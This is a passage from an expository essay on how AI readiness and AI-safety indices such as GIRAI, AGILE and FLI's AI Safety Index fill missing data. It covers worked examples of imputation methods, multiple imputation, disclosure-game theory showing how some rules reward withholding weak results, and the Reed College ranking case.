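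When more than one peer group seems suitable, the researchers check that the estimate is plausible and does not distort the country's score too much. A country's peers can therefore differ from one indicator to the next. The check should catch absurd values, but it depends on what the researchers already expect of the country.

GIRAI fills some gaps with zeros instead of estimates. One of the 15 indicators measures systems for exchanging data between organisations. If the source reports no system in a country, GIRAI gives that country a zero, so the indicator appears to have complete data for all 135 countries.

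### Last year's figure and average growth

The team behind China's AGILE Index starts from the country's own past. If an indicator has a value for last year but not for this year, Zeng and colleagues multiply last year's value by the average growth rate across all countries:

$$\hat{x}_{c,t} = x_{c,t-1} \times (1 + \bar{g})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{c,t}$ is the estimate for country $c$ in year $t$, $x_{c,t-1}$ is the country's value in the previous year, and $\bar{g}$ is the average growth rate. In the job advert example, the five countries grew by 20%, 25%, 25%, 60% and 20%, an average of 30%. The estimate for X is 15 × 1.3 = 19.5.

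This method preserves a country's unusually high or low level but assumes that its growth is typical, which can cause errors. In the index's own data, documented AI incidents rose 1.8-fold in the United States in 2024 and 2.1-fold in the other countries. If the American count had been missing, estimating it from the average growth of all 40 countries would have given a figure about a sixth too high. The index counts incidents against a country, so the estimate would have lowered the American score slightly.

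Small countries can also distort the growth rate. D's rise from 5 to 8 adverts is the largest in percentage terms and accounts for much of the 30% average, while the five countries' combined total grew by only 26%. The method is riskiest when the data are missing for the same reason that the figure changed. A country in a war or a financial crisis may stop publishing statistics just as its AI sector shrinks, and the estimate would show it growing. Errors would also build up if the gap lasted. With average growth of 30% a year, three years of estimates would more than double the figure of a country that had not grown.

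The method needs a figure for the previous year, so it may have been of little use for the 26 countries added in 2025, when the index grew from 14 countries to 40. Where there is no earlier figure, the team estimates the missing value from the country's other scores.

Zeng and colleagues also estimate missing data within an indicator. To measure the share of women among AI researchers, they assume that 22.9% of the authors whose gender they could not identify are women. If half of a country's authors are unidentified, and women make up 40% of both the identified and the unidentified authors, their estimated share would be about 31%.

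Other country indices estimate missing years from a longer run of data. *Data interpolation, extrapolation and imputation*, a guide to an index with indicators such as exports and poverty, describes filling a gap by drawing a straight line between the years on either side. If a country's value was 10 in 2020 and 16 in 2022, the estimate for 2021 would be 13. Under the guide's rules, this requires more than eight observations. Stanford's 2024 tool covers only the seven years from 2017 to 2023, so none of its indicators would qualify.

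### Why estimates hide uncertainty

The next table applies the methods to two versions of country X. In one, X is far ahead of its neighbours, as in the example so far. In the other, X resembles D and E.

| Method | X is ahead (15 last year, true value now 18) | X is typical (5 last year, true value now 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all countries | 10 | 10 |
| Average of D and E | 7 | 7 |
| Last year's figure and average growth | 19.5 | 6.5 |
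| Zero scoring | 0 | 0 |

The median and the peer average give X the same value in both cases, because the only thing they use about X is its group. Filling a gap this way erases any difference between a country and the typical one, so an indicator with many gaps makes countries look more alike than they are. If half of a group's values are missing and an index fills them with the average of the rest, the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the values are) falls by about 29%.

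The composite score also treats an average of two peer countries as if it were as reliable as a figure from a national statistics office, and the published rank doesn't show which was used.

A statistical method called multiple imputation avoids this problem. Donald Rubin, who also devised the classification of missing data described earlier, developed it for surveys. To apply it to an index, researchers would use similar countries to estimate a range of plausible values for the gap. They would draw one value at random from this range, calculate all the scores and ranks, and repeat the process many times. The differences between the resulting rankings show how much the ranks depend on the missing value.

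Suppose a country scores 70 and 50 on two indicators and has no value for a third, and all three have equal weight. Five similar countries score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on the third indicator. A peer average fills the gap with 40 and gives the country a composite score of 53.3, just ahead of a rival with 52. Now take each of the five values in turn:

| Value drawn for the gap | Composite score | Ahead of the rival? |
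|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.7 | No |
| 30 | 50.0 | No |
| 40 | 53.3 | Yes |
| 50 | 56.7 | Yes |
| 60 | 60.0 | Yes |

The average score is still 53.3, but the country is ahead in only three cases out of five. Rubin's formula for the uncertainty that a missing value adds is

$$T = \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where $m$ is the number of repetitions and $B$ is the variance of the scores, a measure of how much they differ between repetitions. Here $m$ is 5 and $B$ is 27.8, so $T$ is 33.3. Its square root gives a standard error of about 5.8 points, far more than the lead of 1.3 points. An honest table would show the two countries as roughly level.

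Multiple imputation does not remove bias. If the country withheld its result because it was bad, all the draws come from a range that is too high. Index compilers can check how much this matters by lowering every draw and repeating the calculation. If they subtract 10 from each draw, the country is ahead in only two cases out of five. They also need a reasonable number of similar countries, because two neighbours give little information about what range is plausible.

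According to their published methods, Stanford, Oxford Insights, GIRAI and AGILE all fill each gap with a single value. Stanford's researchers have suggested letting users see how different ways of filling gaps affect the ranking, which would at least show which positions depend on estimates.

### GIRAI's comparison with zero scoring

GIRAI tested its estimates in a statistical audit, which recalculated the ranking with zeros in their place as part of a wider set of robustness tests. Most countries' ranks changed little, but Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine moved by 10 or more places, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine by at least four. These countries presumably fell, because a zero cannot be higher than the estimate it replaces. Adeleke and colleagues report the audit's conclusion that the results for Antigua and Barbuda and for Palestine may reflect the estimation method rather than the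 countries' actual policies.

The stability of the other ranks is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because GIRAI had few gaps to fill. According to the coverage figures, the 15 outside indicators are missing 73 of 2,025 values. Nine countries account for 41 of these, so at least 94 of the 135 countries have no gaps. Their scores are the same with either method, and their ranks change only when another country's score moves past theirs.

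Palestine lacks eight of the 15 indicators. Estimates make up between an eighth and a fifth of its score before any penalty, depending on which indicators are missing. No group of neighbours is a good guide to Palestine, because war has disrupted its public services. Antigua and Barbuda lacks five indicators and has few high-income Caribbean neighbours to compare it with.

The number of gaps is a poor guide to how far a country moves in the ranking. Kosovo lacks seven indicators but moved fewer than four places. Oman and Ukraine moved at least four, although neither is among the nine countries with the most gaps. One reason is that the indicators have different weights. Compliance with labour rights makes up 3% of a country's score before any penalty, and cybersecurity only 1.2%. A gap also affects a country's rank more when other countries have nearly the same score.

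Replacing a country's estimate with zero shows how far the country could fall if the estimate is much too high, but not how far it could rise if the estimate is too low. Repeating the calculation with values drawn from its peer group would show both, and would give more realistic ranges, because zero is an unlikely value for something like literacy or public services.

### Which countries lack data

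Of the nine countries with the most gaps in GIRAI, Palestine, Kosovo and Hong Kong have a disputed or special status, which often keeps them out of international datasets. Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Lucia and Belize have very small populations. The others are Turkmenistan, the Central African Republic and Lesotho. Adeleke and colleagues think most of the gaps arise because the original sources do not cover these places. The World Justice Project, which surveys the rule of law around the world, supplies two of the indicators but covers only 116 of GIRAI's 135 countries, so those two indicators account for 38 of the 73 gaps.

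Missing data is a particular problem for African countries. Diallo and colleagues checked how many of the African Union's 55 members appeared in several AI ratings, counting a country as covered if a rating had at least one indicator for it. Oxford Insights' 2022 index covered 52 of them, but Stanford's 2023 AI Index report covered only 16.

An index can include a country even when some of its data are missing. The 2022 Oxford Insights index took its measure of open government data from the Global Data Barometer, which covers 23 African states. According to Diallo and colleagues, countries without data got a zero. At least 29 of the 52 African countries in the index must therefore have scored zero on open data because it had not been measured, which lowered their scores and the continent's average. The peer averages in the 2024 edition would avoid these zeros, but they might overstate how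 open the unmeasured countries are if researchers tend to start with governments that publish more.

Estimating missing values does not help when an index wrongly records something as absent. Stanford's 2021 report listed Kenya and Tunisia as the only African countries with an AI strategy. Mauritius and Egypt had published theirs in 2018 and 2019, and Stanford did not correct the omission until 2023. Such an error looks like a real zero in the data, so no rule for missing values would detect it.

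### Who gets a rank at all

Index producers can also leave a country unranked if they have too little data on it. In 2024 Oxford Insights left out the seven countries that had data for less than half of its 40 indicators: North Korea, Dominica, Micronesia, Monaco, Nauru, Palau and Tuvalu. North Korea is secretive, and the other six are among the smallest states in the world. A country with data for exactly 20 indicators is ranked like any other, although half of its indicators may be estimates.

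The cutoff also affects the countries that stay in. Peer averages come only from countries with data, so if the worst-documented countries also perform worst, the average for their neighbours will be too high. A higher cutoff makes each published score more reliable but leaves out more small and poor countries. The 2025 edition rates 195 countries, seven more than in 2024, so it probably includes the seven that Oxford Insights had left out. These countries may have data for enough of the new set of 69 indicators, or Oxford Insights may have relaxed the rule.

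Some publishers set stricter limits on which countries they cover or rank. The OECD planned to cover as many countries as possible in its AI index, even if some had data for only a subset of indicators. The index it launched covers only OECD members, most of which have well-funded statistical offices, and the OECD still had to impute some missing values. WITSA (2026), an international federation of technology industry associations, includes 128 economies in its Global AI Index but gives measured positions to only 105.

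The result also depends on which indicators count towards the minimum. Palestine has values for 30 of GIRAI's 38 indicators, because the survey always produces a score, and would pass a test that required half. It would fail the same test if GIRAI counted only the 15 outside indicators, because it has values for just seven of them.

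## Filling gaps from a company's or country's own overall score

When a country has no figure from the previous year to build on, the AGILE Index fills the gap from the country's other scores. If part of an indicator is missing, Zeng and colleagues calculate the indicator from the parts they have, fill the gap with the result and calculate the indicator again. If a whole indicator is missing, they use the score of its domain in the same way, and if a whole domain is missing, they use the score of its pillar.

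Suppose a domain has three equally weighted indicators, and a country scores 40 and 70 on two of them and has no value for the third. The average of the two known scores is 55. Filling the gap with 55 leaves the domain's average at 55.

### Why the second calculation changes nothing

This happens with any numbers and any weights. Let $O$ be the set of indicators for which the country has a value, and let $W$ be their share of the total weight. The first line below calculates the score $S$ from the available data, and the second calculates the score $S'$ after writing $S$ into every gap:

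$$S = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i \in O} w_i x_i, \quad \text{so} \quad \sum_{i \in O} w_i x_i = W S$$

$$S' = \sum_{i \in O} w_i x_i + (1 - W)\,S = W S + (1 - W)\,S = S$$

Filling a gap with a company's or country's own average adds no information, because that average comes entirely from its existing scores. It has the same effect as dropping the missing indicator and spreading its weight proportionally over the others. Stanford's Vibrancy Tool reweights this way when an indicator is missing for every country. Own-average imputation does so for one country at a time, so two countries in the same ranking can have scores built on different weights.

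Missing data can shift the weights a lot. AGILE's AI development pillar makes up a quarter of the total score and has three domains, each worth one twelfth. If one of these domains had three indicators, each would normally count for one thirty-sixth. For a country with a value for only one of them, that indicator would count for one twelfth, three times as much.

Adeleke and colleagues point out that leaving a gap blank is also a form of imputation, although it is sometimes presented as neutral because the raters do not have to invent a number. They think an average of similar countries is usually better because it is a value for the same indicator. If a country has no cybersecurity score, its peers' cybersecurity scores have the right subject and range, unlike its own scores for data protection and peace.

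In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's auditors make the same point about a much older ranking, which covers 139 economies and 78 indicators. The index's compilers have always left gaps blank so that others can reproduce their scores. The auditors call this "shadow" imputation and warn that the indicators a country does have can dominate its score and push its rank up or down. They compared the published ranking with two versions that estimated the missing values. Few economies moved far, probably because the index admits only those with at least 66% of the data. Only Botswana moved by more than 20 places, and only when the auditors also changed the formula for combining the pillars.

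The proof holds for ordinary averages, but AGILE also standardises the averages for some domains, rescaling them so that the mean across countries is 50 and the standard deviation is 25. Read literally, the method fills the gap with this rescaled score. Suppose the domain averages have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12.5, and a country has data for two of three indicators and averages 60 on them. Its standardised score is 70. Filling the gap with 70 raises its average to 63.3 and its standardised score to about 77. A country that averaged 40 would fall from 30 to about 23. Countries with gaps would then move further from the middle without any new evidence about them. If the team instead fills the gap with the average before rescaling, the scores don't change and the proof applies.

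### Filling a gap from the overall rank

A rater could also fill the gap based on a company's place in the ranking, assuming that the leading company probably does well on whatever it has not published. No published AI rating appears to do this, so the following example is hypothetical.

A rater scores three companies on two equally weighted indicators. Company A scores 60 on the first and has no value for the second. Company B scores 60 and 70, for an overall score of 65. Company C scores 45 and 35, for an overall score of 40. The rater fills A's gap with 90 if A ranks first overall, 50 if second and 10 if third.

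| Rank the rater assumes for A | Value in the gap | A's total | B's total | C's total | A's resulting rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 75 | 65 | 40 | First |
| Second | 50 | 55 | 65 | 40 | Second |
| Third | 10 | 35 | 65 | 40 | Third |

Whether the rater assumes that A is first, second or third, the calculation gives A that same rank. The data don't determine which row is right, because A's rank depends on the filled value, which itself depends on A's rank.

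The outcome therefore depends on the ranking the rater starts with. If the rater first ranks A on its one known score of 60, A is second and stays second. If the rater first fills the gap with a zero, A's total is 30 and it ranks third. The rule then raises its total to 35, but it stays third. If the rater starts from last year's ranking, in which A was first, A stays first.

Own-average imputation does not have this problem, because A's total must satisfy $S = (60 + S)/2$, and the only solution is 60. The rank rule can have several solutions because moving one place changes the filled value by a large amount, which can be enough to move the company past its neighbour. Giving the second indicator a small weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. If that indicator counts for only a tenth of the total, B has 61 and C has 44, while A gets 63 if assumed first, 59 if assumed second and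 55 if assumed third. Assuming that A is first or second still gives a consistent ranking, but assuming that it is third does not, because a score of 55 puts A above C.

Expert reviewers could do something similar without a formula. A reviewer who thinks of a company as the industry leader may assume its unpublished practices are good, and the resulting grades would support its reputation. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting this when grades are confidential.

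### Indicators that agree because of the filling

Own-average imputation leaves a country's score unchanged, but the filled values now look like observations and affect the statistics that index compilers use to check whether their indicators belong together. The most common of these statistics is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

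In the next table, four countries have scores on two equally weighted, unrelated indicators. Countries 1 and 4 then lose their second score, and each country's own average, which here is its first score, fills the gap.

| Country | First indicator | Second indicator, true value | Second indicator after filling | True total | Total after filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 (filled) | 40 | 20 |
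| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 80 (filled) | 60 | 80 |

The correlation between the two indicators rises from 0 to 0.89, and the correlation between the second indicator and the total rises from 0.71 to 0.98. The latter starts well above zero because the indicator is half of the total. The size of the effect depends on which values are missing. Five of the six possible pairs of gaps in this table raise both correlations, and the other, countries 2 and 3, lowers them.

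*The impact of missing data rates and imputation methods* (Baniamer, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger simulation. Baniamer generated the answers of 5,000 test takers to 50 questions, deleted up to half of the answers at random and filled the gaps in three ways. One method combined each person's average with the average for the question. A single underlying factor explained 73.6% of the variation in the complete answers, but 81.1% when half were missing and filled by this method. The other two methods, which were more sophisticated, also raised the figure, to just under 80%.

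The method that made the data look most coherent was the least accurate. Its filled values matched 54% of the deleted answers, compared with 67% for the other two. Baniamer concludes that all three methods preserve the pattern of a single underlying trait, which is correct for this simulation because the test was designed to measure one trait. But the results show that greater coherence is not evidence that the filled values are right.

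The effect can also be small. *Polish adaptation and validation of the hip disability and osteoarthritis outcome score* compared own-average filling with multiple imputation on a questionnaire for 157 patients. Own-average filling gave a higher correlation with the total for a few questions, by at most 0.06.

Compilers of country indices often cite correlations as evidence that an index is sound, but filling gaps from a country's own scores can inflate those correlations. The Global Innovation Index audit reports that one factor explains between 61% and 81% of the variation within each pillar, and GIRAI's audit looks for correlations of at least 0.30 between related indicators. GIRAI's indicators for low-carbon energy and the rule of law had a correlation of only 0.14. If an index had just these two indicators, on the same scale, and filled a random half of the energy values with each country's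 own rule-of-law score, the correlation would rise to about 0.57 and the pair would pass the test. The risk is slight in GIRAI itself, which has few gaps and fills them from peers.

The problem gets worse when the weights come from the data, because filling an indicator's gaps this way can increase its weight. Principal component analysis, one such method, finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation and gives more weight to indicators that move together. For example, if three indicators have equal spread, the first two have a correlation of 0.5, and the third is unrelated to either, the method gives the third no weight. If half of the third indicator's values are then deleted at random and filled with each country's average on the other two, its correlation with each of them rises to about 0.40 and its weight rises to about 32%.

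Compilers can mark filled values and calculate correlations and weights only from observed ones. This is especially easy when they fill gaps with a company's or country's own average, because leaving the gaps blank would produce the same scores.

AGILE justifies its method by the "strong correlations" between different pieces of data. Those correlations should be calculated only from countries with complete data. If they include filled values, the method itself will strengthen them, and it will seem better supported in each edition that has more gaps.

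### When a strong record is good evidence

The best argument for own-average imputation is that good practices tend to go together. A company with a serious safety team is more likely to test its models carefully, publish the results and protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic leading in five of the six domains. If its grade in one domain were missing, a high grade would be a better guess than a low one.

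Research on questionnaires supports this defence. *Managing missing items in the Fagerström Test for Nicotine Dependence* compared six ways of handling unanswered questions about smoking, and own-average imputation performed best overall. Its largest error in the average score was 0.3% when 9% of the answers were missing and 6% when 35% were missing.

Methods for filling gaps can be tested more strictly in criminal justice, where researchers can check scores against what people later did. Perley-Robertson, Pham and Hilton (2025), in *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy*, studied 267 Canadian men charged with violence against a partner, using two standard checklists, of 13 and 20 items, that estimate the risk of reoffending. The researchers deleted up to half of the items for a third, two thirds or all of the men, and compared zero scoring, own-average imputation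 and multiple imputation. None of the three made the checklists noticeably worse at telling who was more likely to reoffend, but zero scoring made the men look less dangerous than they were. The researchers recommend own averages over zeros for practical use.

These results are only partly relevant to AI ratings. The items on a checklist all measure one thing, while a scorecard deliberately covers different subjects. The researchers also deleted answers at random, whereas a company chooses what to withhold and, if it knows the rule, can gain by hiding any result below its own average. The manual for the 13-item checklist allows assessors to fill in up to five missing items with the person's own average and advises against using the tool if more are missing. AGILE's published method sets no comparable limit and allows the rest of a pillar to stand in for a whole domain. However, *The Effect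 of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy of Correctional Risk Assessment Tools*, an earlier study, found that developers of such checklists do not seem to have based their limits on tests.

The defence also supports a more cautious estimate than the full average. Suppose two indicators each have a mean of 50 and the same spread, and the correlation between them is $r$. The best straight-line prediction of the missing score from a known score $x$ is

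$$\hat{x} = 50 + r\,(x - 50)$$

If a country scores 80 on the known indicator and the correlation is 0.6, its predicted score on the missing indicator is 68. Own-average imputation would enter 80, which would be right only if the correlation were perfect, so it tends to overrate strong performers and underrate weak ones.

### Hiding known values to test the rule

Raters can test a rule for filling gaps by hiding values they already know, applying the rule and comparing its estimates with the actual values. The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is convenient for this because it has no gaps, with a letter grade for each of eight companies in each of six domains, 48 in all. The grades convert to numbers on the usual American scale, on which a B is 3.0, a C+ is 2.3 and an F is 0.

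The table compares three ways of estimating a missing grade, tested by hiding each grade in turn. The error is the average distance between the estimate and the real grade. One step on the scale, such as from C to C+, is about 0.3.

| Estimate for the hidden grade | Average error |
|---|---|
| The company's average in the other five domains | 0.60 |
| The other seven companies' average in the same domain | 0.71 |
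| The company's own average, adjusted for how low grades are in the domain | 0.38 |

A company's own average predicts its grade in a domain better than the other companies' average does, so companies that do well in some domains tend to do well in others. But it is still off by about two steps, and the direction of its errors depends on the domain. In existential safety, which covers preventing catastrophe from future AI systems, no company did better than a D, and the estimates were too high for all eight, by 1.2 points on average. Anthropic's estimate was 2.8, nearly a B, but its real grade was a D. In information sharing, the estimates were too low for seven of the eight companies. xAI's was 0.66, just below a D-, but its real grade was a C.

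The third method corrects for this by adjusting the company's own average up or down by the difference between the other companies' grades in the hidden domain and their grades elsewhere. For Anthropic's existential safety grade, this lowers the estimate from 2.8 to 1.7, which is much closer but still too high. The adjustment matters less in an index like AGILE, which puts most indicators on a scale with a mean of 50 before averaging them. A country's average therefore does not mix easy indicators with hard ones.

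Anyone who wants to fill gaps with a company's or country's own average could run the same test on their own data. The result here is rough because it covers only eight companies. The same reviewers also graded several domains, so a good impression in one may have raised the grades in another. A rule would be more trustworthy if it did well across several editions and against simple alternatives like those in the table.

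Hiding published grades at random could show that the rule estimates those grades well, but the rule might still estimate the missing ones badly. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025), a statistics paper, shows that a test on known values can favour the wrong method if the missing values follow a different pattern. Missing grades follow a different pattern when companies withhold bad results.

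A better test would use values that were missing at first but became available later. Statistical offices often release figures after an index is published, and a company may disclose a test result a year late or under a new law. A rater who kept the original estimates could compare them with these figures. If the late results were consistently lower, the rater would know to lower estimates for missing values, and by roughly how much. Some results will never come out, and they may be the worst ones, but late disclosures are still closer to the missing data than known values that a rater hides on purpose.

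## When withholding information raises a score

A company that knows how a rater fills gaps can work out whether publishing a result would help or hurt its score. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. Some rules for missing data instead encourage companies to withhold results, and those with the worst results gain most from doing so.

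### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose five companies have true scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on some measure of safety. Each knows its own score, while customers know the five scores but not which company has which. If nobody publishes, customers can only assume that each company has the average score, 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the three silent companies average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes, and customers can conclude that the remaining company has 10 even though it published nothing.

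Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, call this process "unraveling" and list its conditions. Companies must not be able to lie, customers must be able to verify what companies publish, and publishing must cost little. Customers must also know that a silent company has the information and draw the right conclusion from its silence.

Two well-known papers relaxed these conditions. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Suppose a company loses the equivalent of 15 points by publishing because competitors learn from it. The companies with 90, 70 and 50 still publish in turn. The company with 30 would be left with 15 if it published. It does better to stay silent alongside the company with 10, because customers then value each of them at 20.

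In 1985, Ronald Dye considered what happens when a company may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half of all companies have never measured their score and customers cannot tell which ones. Most silent companies then have no result, and customers would expect a silent company to score about 41. A company that knows it scored 30 or 10 can therefore look better by staying silent.

Both exceptions apply to AI companies. Details of a model's training can help competitors, and outsiders often don't know whether a company has run a particular safety test. Jin and colleagues also describe later theories in which a company avoids collecting data so nobody can ask for it, or withholds even a good result so it won't have to explain its silence if a later result is bad.

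### What each rule pays for silence

In the theory, customers think less of the companies that stay silent each time a better one discloses. Whether a rater's method also lowers their scores depends on the value it assigns to missing data.

Scoring missing information as zero gives every company that would score above zero a reason to publish, even if readers infer nothing from silence. But a company that would score 10 would still rather take the zero if it considers the drawbacks of publishing as bad as losing 15 points.

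When a rater replaces missing data with a fixed value in the middle of the scale, companies that would score below that value can raise their scores by withholding information. Suppose five companies have a true average of 50, and the rater gives 50 to any company that doesn't disclose. The companies that would score 30 and 10 withhold their information and score 50, which raises the average published score to 62. The company that would score 50 gets the same score either way.

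Peer imputation can do more damage, because the imputed score rises as weak companies stop publishing. The table shows what happens to the five companies when the rater gives those that don't publish the mean score of those that do.

| Companies that publish | Value given to silent companies | Who gains by going silent |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 30 and 10 |
| 90, 70, 50 | 70 | 50 |
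| 90, 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | Nobody |

At the end only the best company publishes, and all five score 90. Filling the gaps with the median, as Stanford's Vibrancy Tool does for countries, gives the same result here. The danger is smaller for countries, because few governments would stop publishing a national statistic to improve their place in an AI index. Companies decide what to publish about each new model, so they have many more opportunities to withhold information.

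Giving silent companies the lowest published score also rewards silence, because the weakest company sets that score. If the company with 10 goes silent, the lowest published score becomes 30, and so does its own. The company with 30 is now the lowest and can raise its score to 50 by going silent. The process again ends with only the best company publishing. Subtracting points from the lowest score works only if the deduction is at least as large as the gap to the next company, here 20 points.

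When an index estimates a missing figure from last year's, as AGILE does, a country whose figure has got worse scores higher by not reporting it. In the earlier job advert example, AGILE's method gave country X an estimate of 19.5. If the true figure had fallen from 15 to 8, reporting it would have cut X's value by more than half. Multiple imputation measures the uncertainty better, but if the plausible values come from the companies that published, a company below their average still gains on average by withholding its figure.

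If a scorecard leaves missing values out of a company's average, the company can raise its score by withholding information on its weakest indicators. Leaving a value out has the same effect as replacing it with the company's average on its other indicators, which is called own-average imputation. Suppose a company would score 80, 60 and 20 on three equally weighted indicators. Its average would be about 53 if it disclosed everything, but 70 if it withheld the information behind the 20.

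| What it publishes | Own-average imputation | Fixed value of 50 | Zero scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 80 and 60 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| Only 80 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 26.7 |

Under own-average imputation, the company does best by publishing only its highest score, 80. It would then outrank a rival that published everything and scored 75 on every indicator. If missing scores are instead set to 50, the company gains by hiding the 20 but not the 60, and if they are set to zero, every omission lowers its score. Requiring a minimum amount of data limits the gain from withholding. The Global Innovation Index's 66% requirement would force this company to publish two of its three scores, so it could reach 70 but not 80.

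The Center for AI Safety's benchmark average follows the own-average rule, since it leaves out Alibaba Cloud's missing test. Outside researchers run those tests, so a company has little control over which results are missing. It has far more control over the tests it runs itself and describes in its own documentation.

Expert reviewers could act more like the customers in the theory and assume the worst when a company has an obvious reason to hide something. When reviewers grade at their own discretion, as FLI's do, it is harder for a company to calculate what it would gain by withholding information, but also what it would gain by publishing it.

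### Penalties that depend on being found out

Scoring missing data as zero does not penalize companies for withholding it when the indicator counts something bad, such as incidents. A company with no recorded incidents gets the best possible result, whether it had none or did not disclose them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added an indicator of this kind, "Major Safety Incidents & Response," in 2026. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's products caused or could have caused serious harm, and evaluates how the company responded. Reviewers can give a company credit for handling an incident well, but they can't mark it down for one that nobody reported. Products with many users also attract more lawsuits and press coverage. FLI mentions the growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots have very large audiences.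 A company with a hundredth of the users could have a more dangerous chatbot and a shorter record of incidents. FLI acknowledges that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the true extent of harm.

Another FLI indicator, in the information-sharing domain, rewards companies for reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. Reporting an incident could therefore raise a company's grade in one domain and lower it in another. The net effect depends on the reviewers' weights.

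A rater can reduce this conflict by penalising a company less for incidents that it reports itself, but the discount may have to be large. If journalists have a 30% chance of uncovering an incident, and the penalty when they do is 10 points, a company that keeps quiet loses 3 points on average. It therefore gains by reporting the incident only if the penalty for doing so is below 3 points.

AGILE applies a similar penalty to countries. Its count of AI incidents comes from an OECD monitor that compiles them from news reports. Zeng and colleagues subtract a country's score for risk exposure from 100, so fewer recorded incidents mean a better result. Risk exposure is one of two domains in a pillar that counts for a quarter of the total. Its weight is one eighth, so a 10-point difference changes a country's total by 1.25 points.

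The United States accounted for 27% of recorded incidents in 2024. It has a large AI industry, but also many journalists who write about AI in English. Zeng and colleagues report that countries below the high-income level score slightly better on governance environment, averaging 72 compared with 71, and attribute this partly to lower exposure to AI risk. But the incident count doesn't show whether these countries use less AI or whether fewer people there document what goes wrong.

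GIRAI penalizes countries whose governments use AI in ways its researchers consider an unacceptable risk. The researchers look for seven kinds of use, including biometric surveillance, social scoring and influence operations, and count at most one case of each. One case lowers a country's final score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. The penalty affects 35 of the 135 countries.

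Adeleke and colleagues recognise the difficulty. Governments tend to publicise their other AI policies, but evidence for these cases must come from public documents or credible reports, which are scarcer where civil society is weak or access to information is restricted. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that fewer than one in five countries require disclosure of the algorithmic systems that governments use. A government that runs a secret surveillance system and prevents journalists from investigating it may escape the penalty altogether.

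GIRAI also rewards disclosure. One of its policy indicators covers the public disclosure of government algorithms and is worth at most 4 points out of 100. Suppose a country with 46 points introduces an exemplary disclosure law and rises to 50. If the disclosures reveal one unacceptable system, the country's score falls to 48, which is still higher than before the law. If they reveal three, it falls to 45.5, which is lower than before the law.

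A penalty still makes sense because, without one, a government could earn a high score for its AI laws while using AI to persecute its citizens. But the absence of a penalty is weak evidence of good conduct, especially in a country where nobody can safely investigate. Raters could publish an estimate of how likely such abuse is to come to light in each country, so that readers can distinguish good conduct from a lack of scrutiny.

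### How people interpret silence in a laboratory

Raters could also leave gaps visible and trust readers to be suspicious of them. Jin and colleagues tested whether people are suspicious enough. In a laboratory at Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played a game for money. In each round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high, much as a company benefits when customers think well of its product.

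If the theory held, every sender with a number above 1 would report it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender said nothing. Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. When senders stayed silent, receivers without feedback guessed about 2.3 on average, so hiding a 2 was more profitable than reporting it. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the sender was silent, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

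The mistakes were hard to correct. Receivers did no better when the stakes were ten times higher. Many people who skilfully hid low numbers as senders failed to suspect the same trick when they were receivers. Near the end of some sessions, the researchers showed participants how often senders had reported each number, but this made no significant difference. Telling people the true number after every round did help. With this feedback, receivers' guesses when senders stayed silent averaged 1.9 over the whole session, and receivers had almost stopped overestimating by the last 15 rounds.

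Readers of an AI scorecard rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them later what an unpublished safety test found. They may therefore be too generous to a company with blank cells. Journalists and regulators are probably more sceptical than students playing a game with abstract numbers, and the researchers warn that the size of the effect could differ outside the laboratory. But they cite similar behaviour in ordinary markets. Most restaurants do not display their hygiene grades unless they have to, and business schools with low rankings are less likely to show them on their websites. A rater who scores blank cells low would at least not add to readers' generosity.

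### A college that refused to answer

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked colleges since 1983, largely from a questionnaire that the colleges fill in. Reed College in Oregon stopped answering in 1995 because it considered the method flawed. The magazine kept ranking the college, and by Reed's account it fell from the top 10 to the bottom quarter within a year.

Students at Reed later tried to work out where the college belonged in the ranking. In *A True Lie about Reed College*, they took data from a federal database that colleges must report to by law. They used two statistical methods to learn how the magazine's scores depended on these data, then tested the results on colleges they had set aside.

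| Ranking | Published score | Predicted score (95% interval) | Published rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65 | 72 (66 to 77) | 54 | 37 |
| 2019 | 60 | 77 (71 to 82) | 90 | 36 |

Reed was the only college in either test whose published score fell outside the predicted range. The 2009 result is weak evidence on its own, because the score missed the range by one point, and one such miss among 25 colleges would be expected by chance. The 2019 score was 11 points below the range, which is much harder to explain by chance.

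The largest discrepancy was in spending. The magazine ranked Reed 169th for financial resources in 2019, even though the college spent about $54,600 per student. Earlham College spent about $48,000 and ranked 50th. By the students' calculation, Reed should have been 30th.

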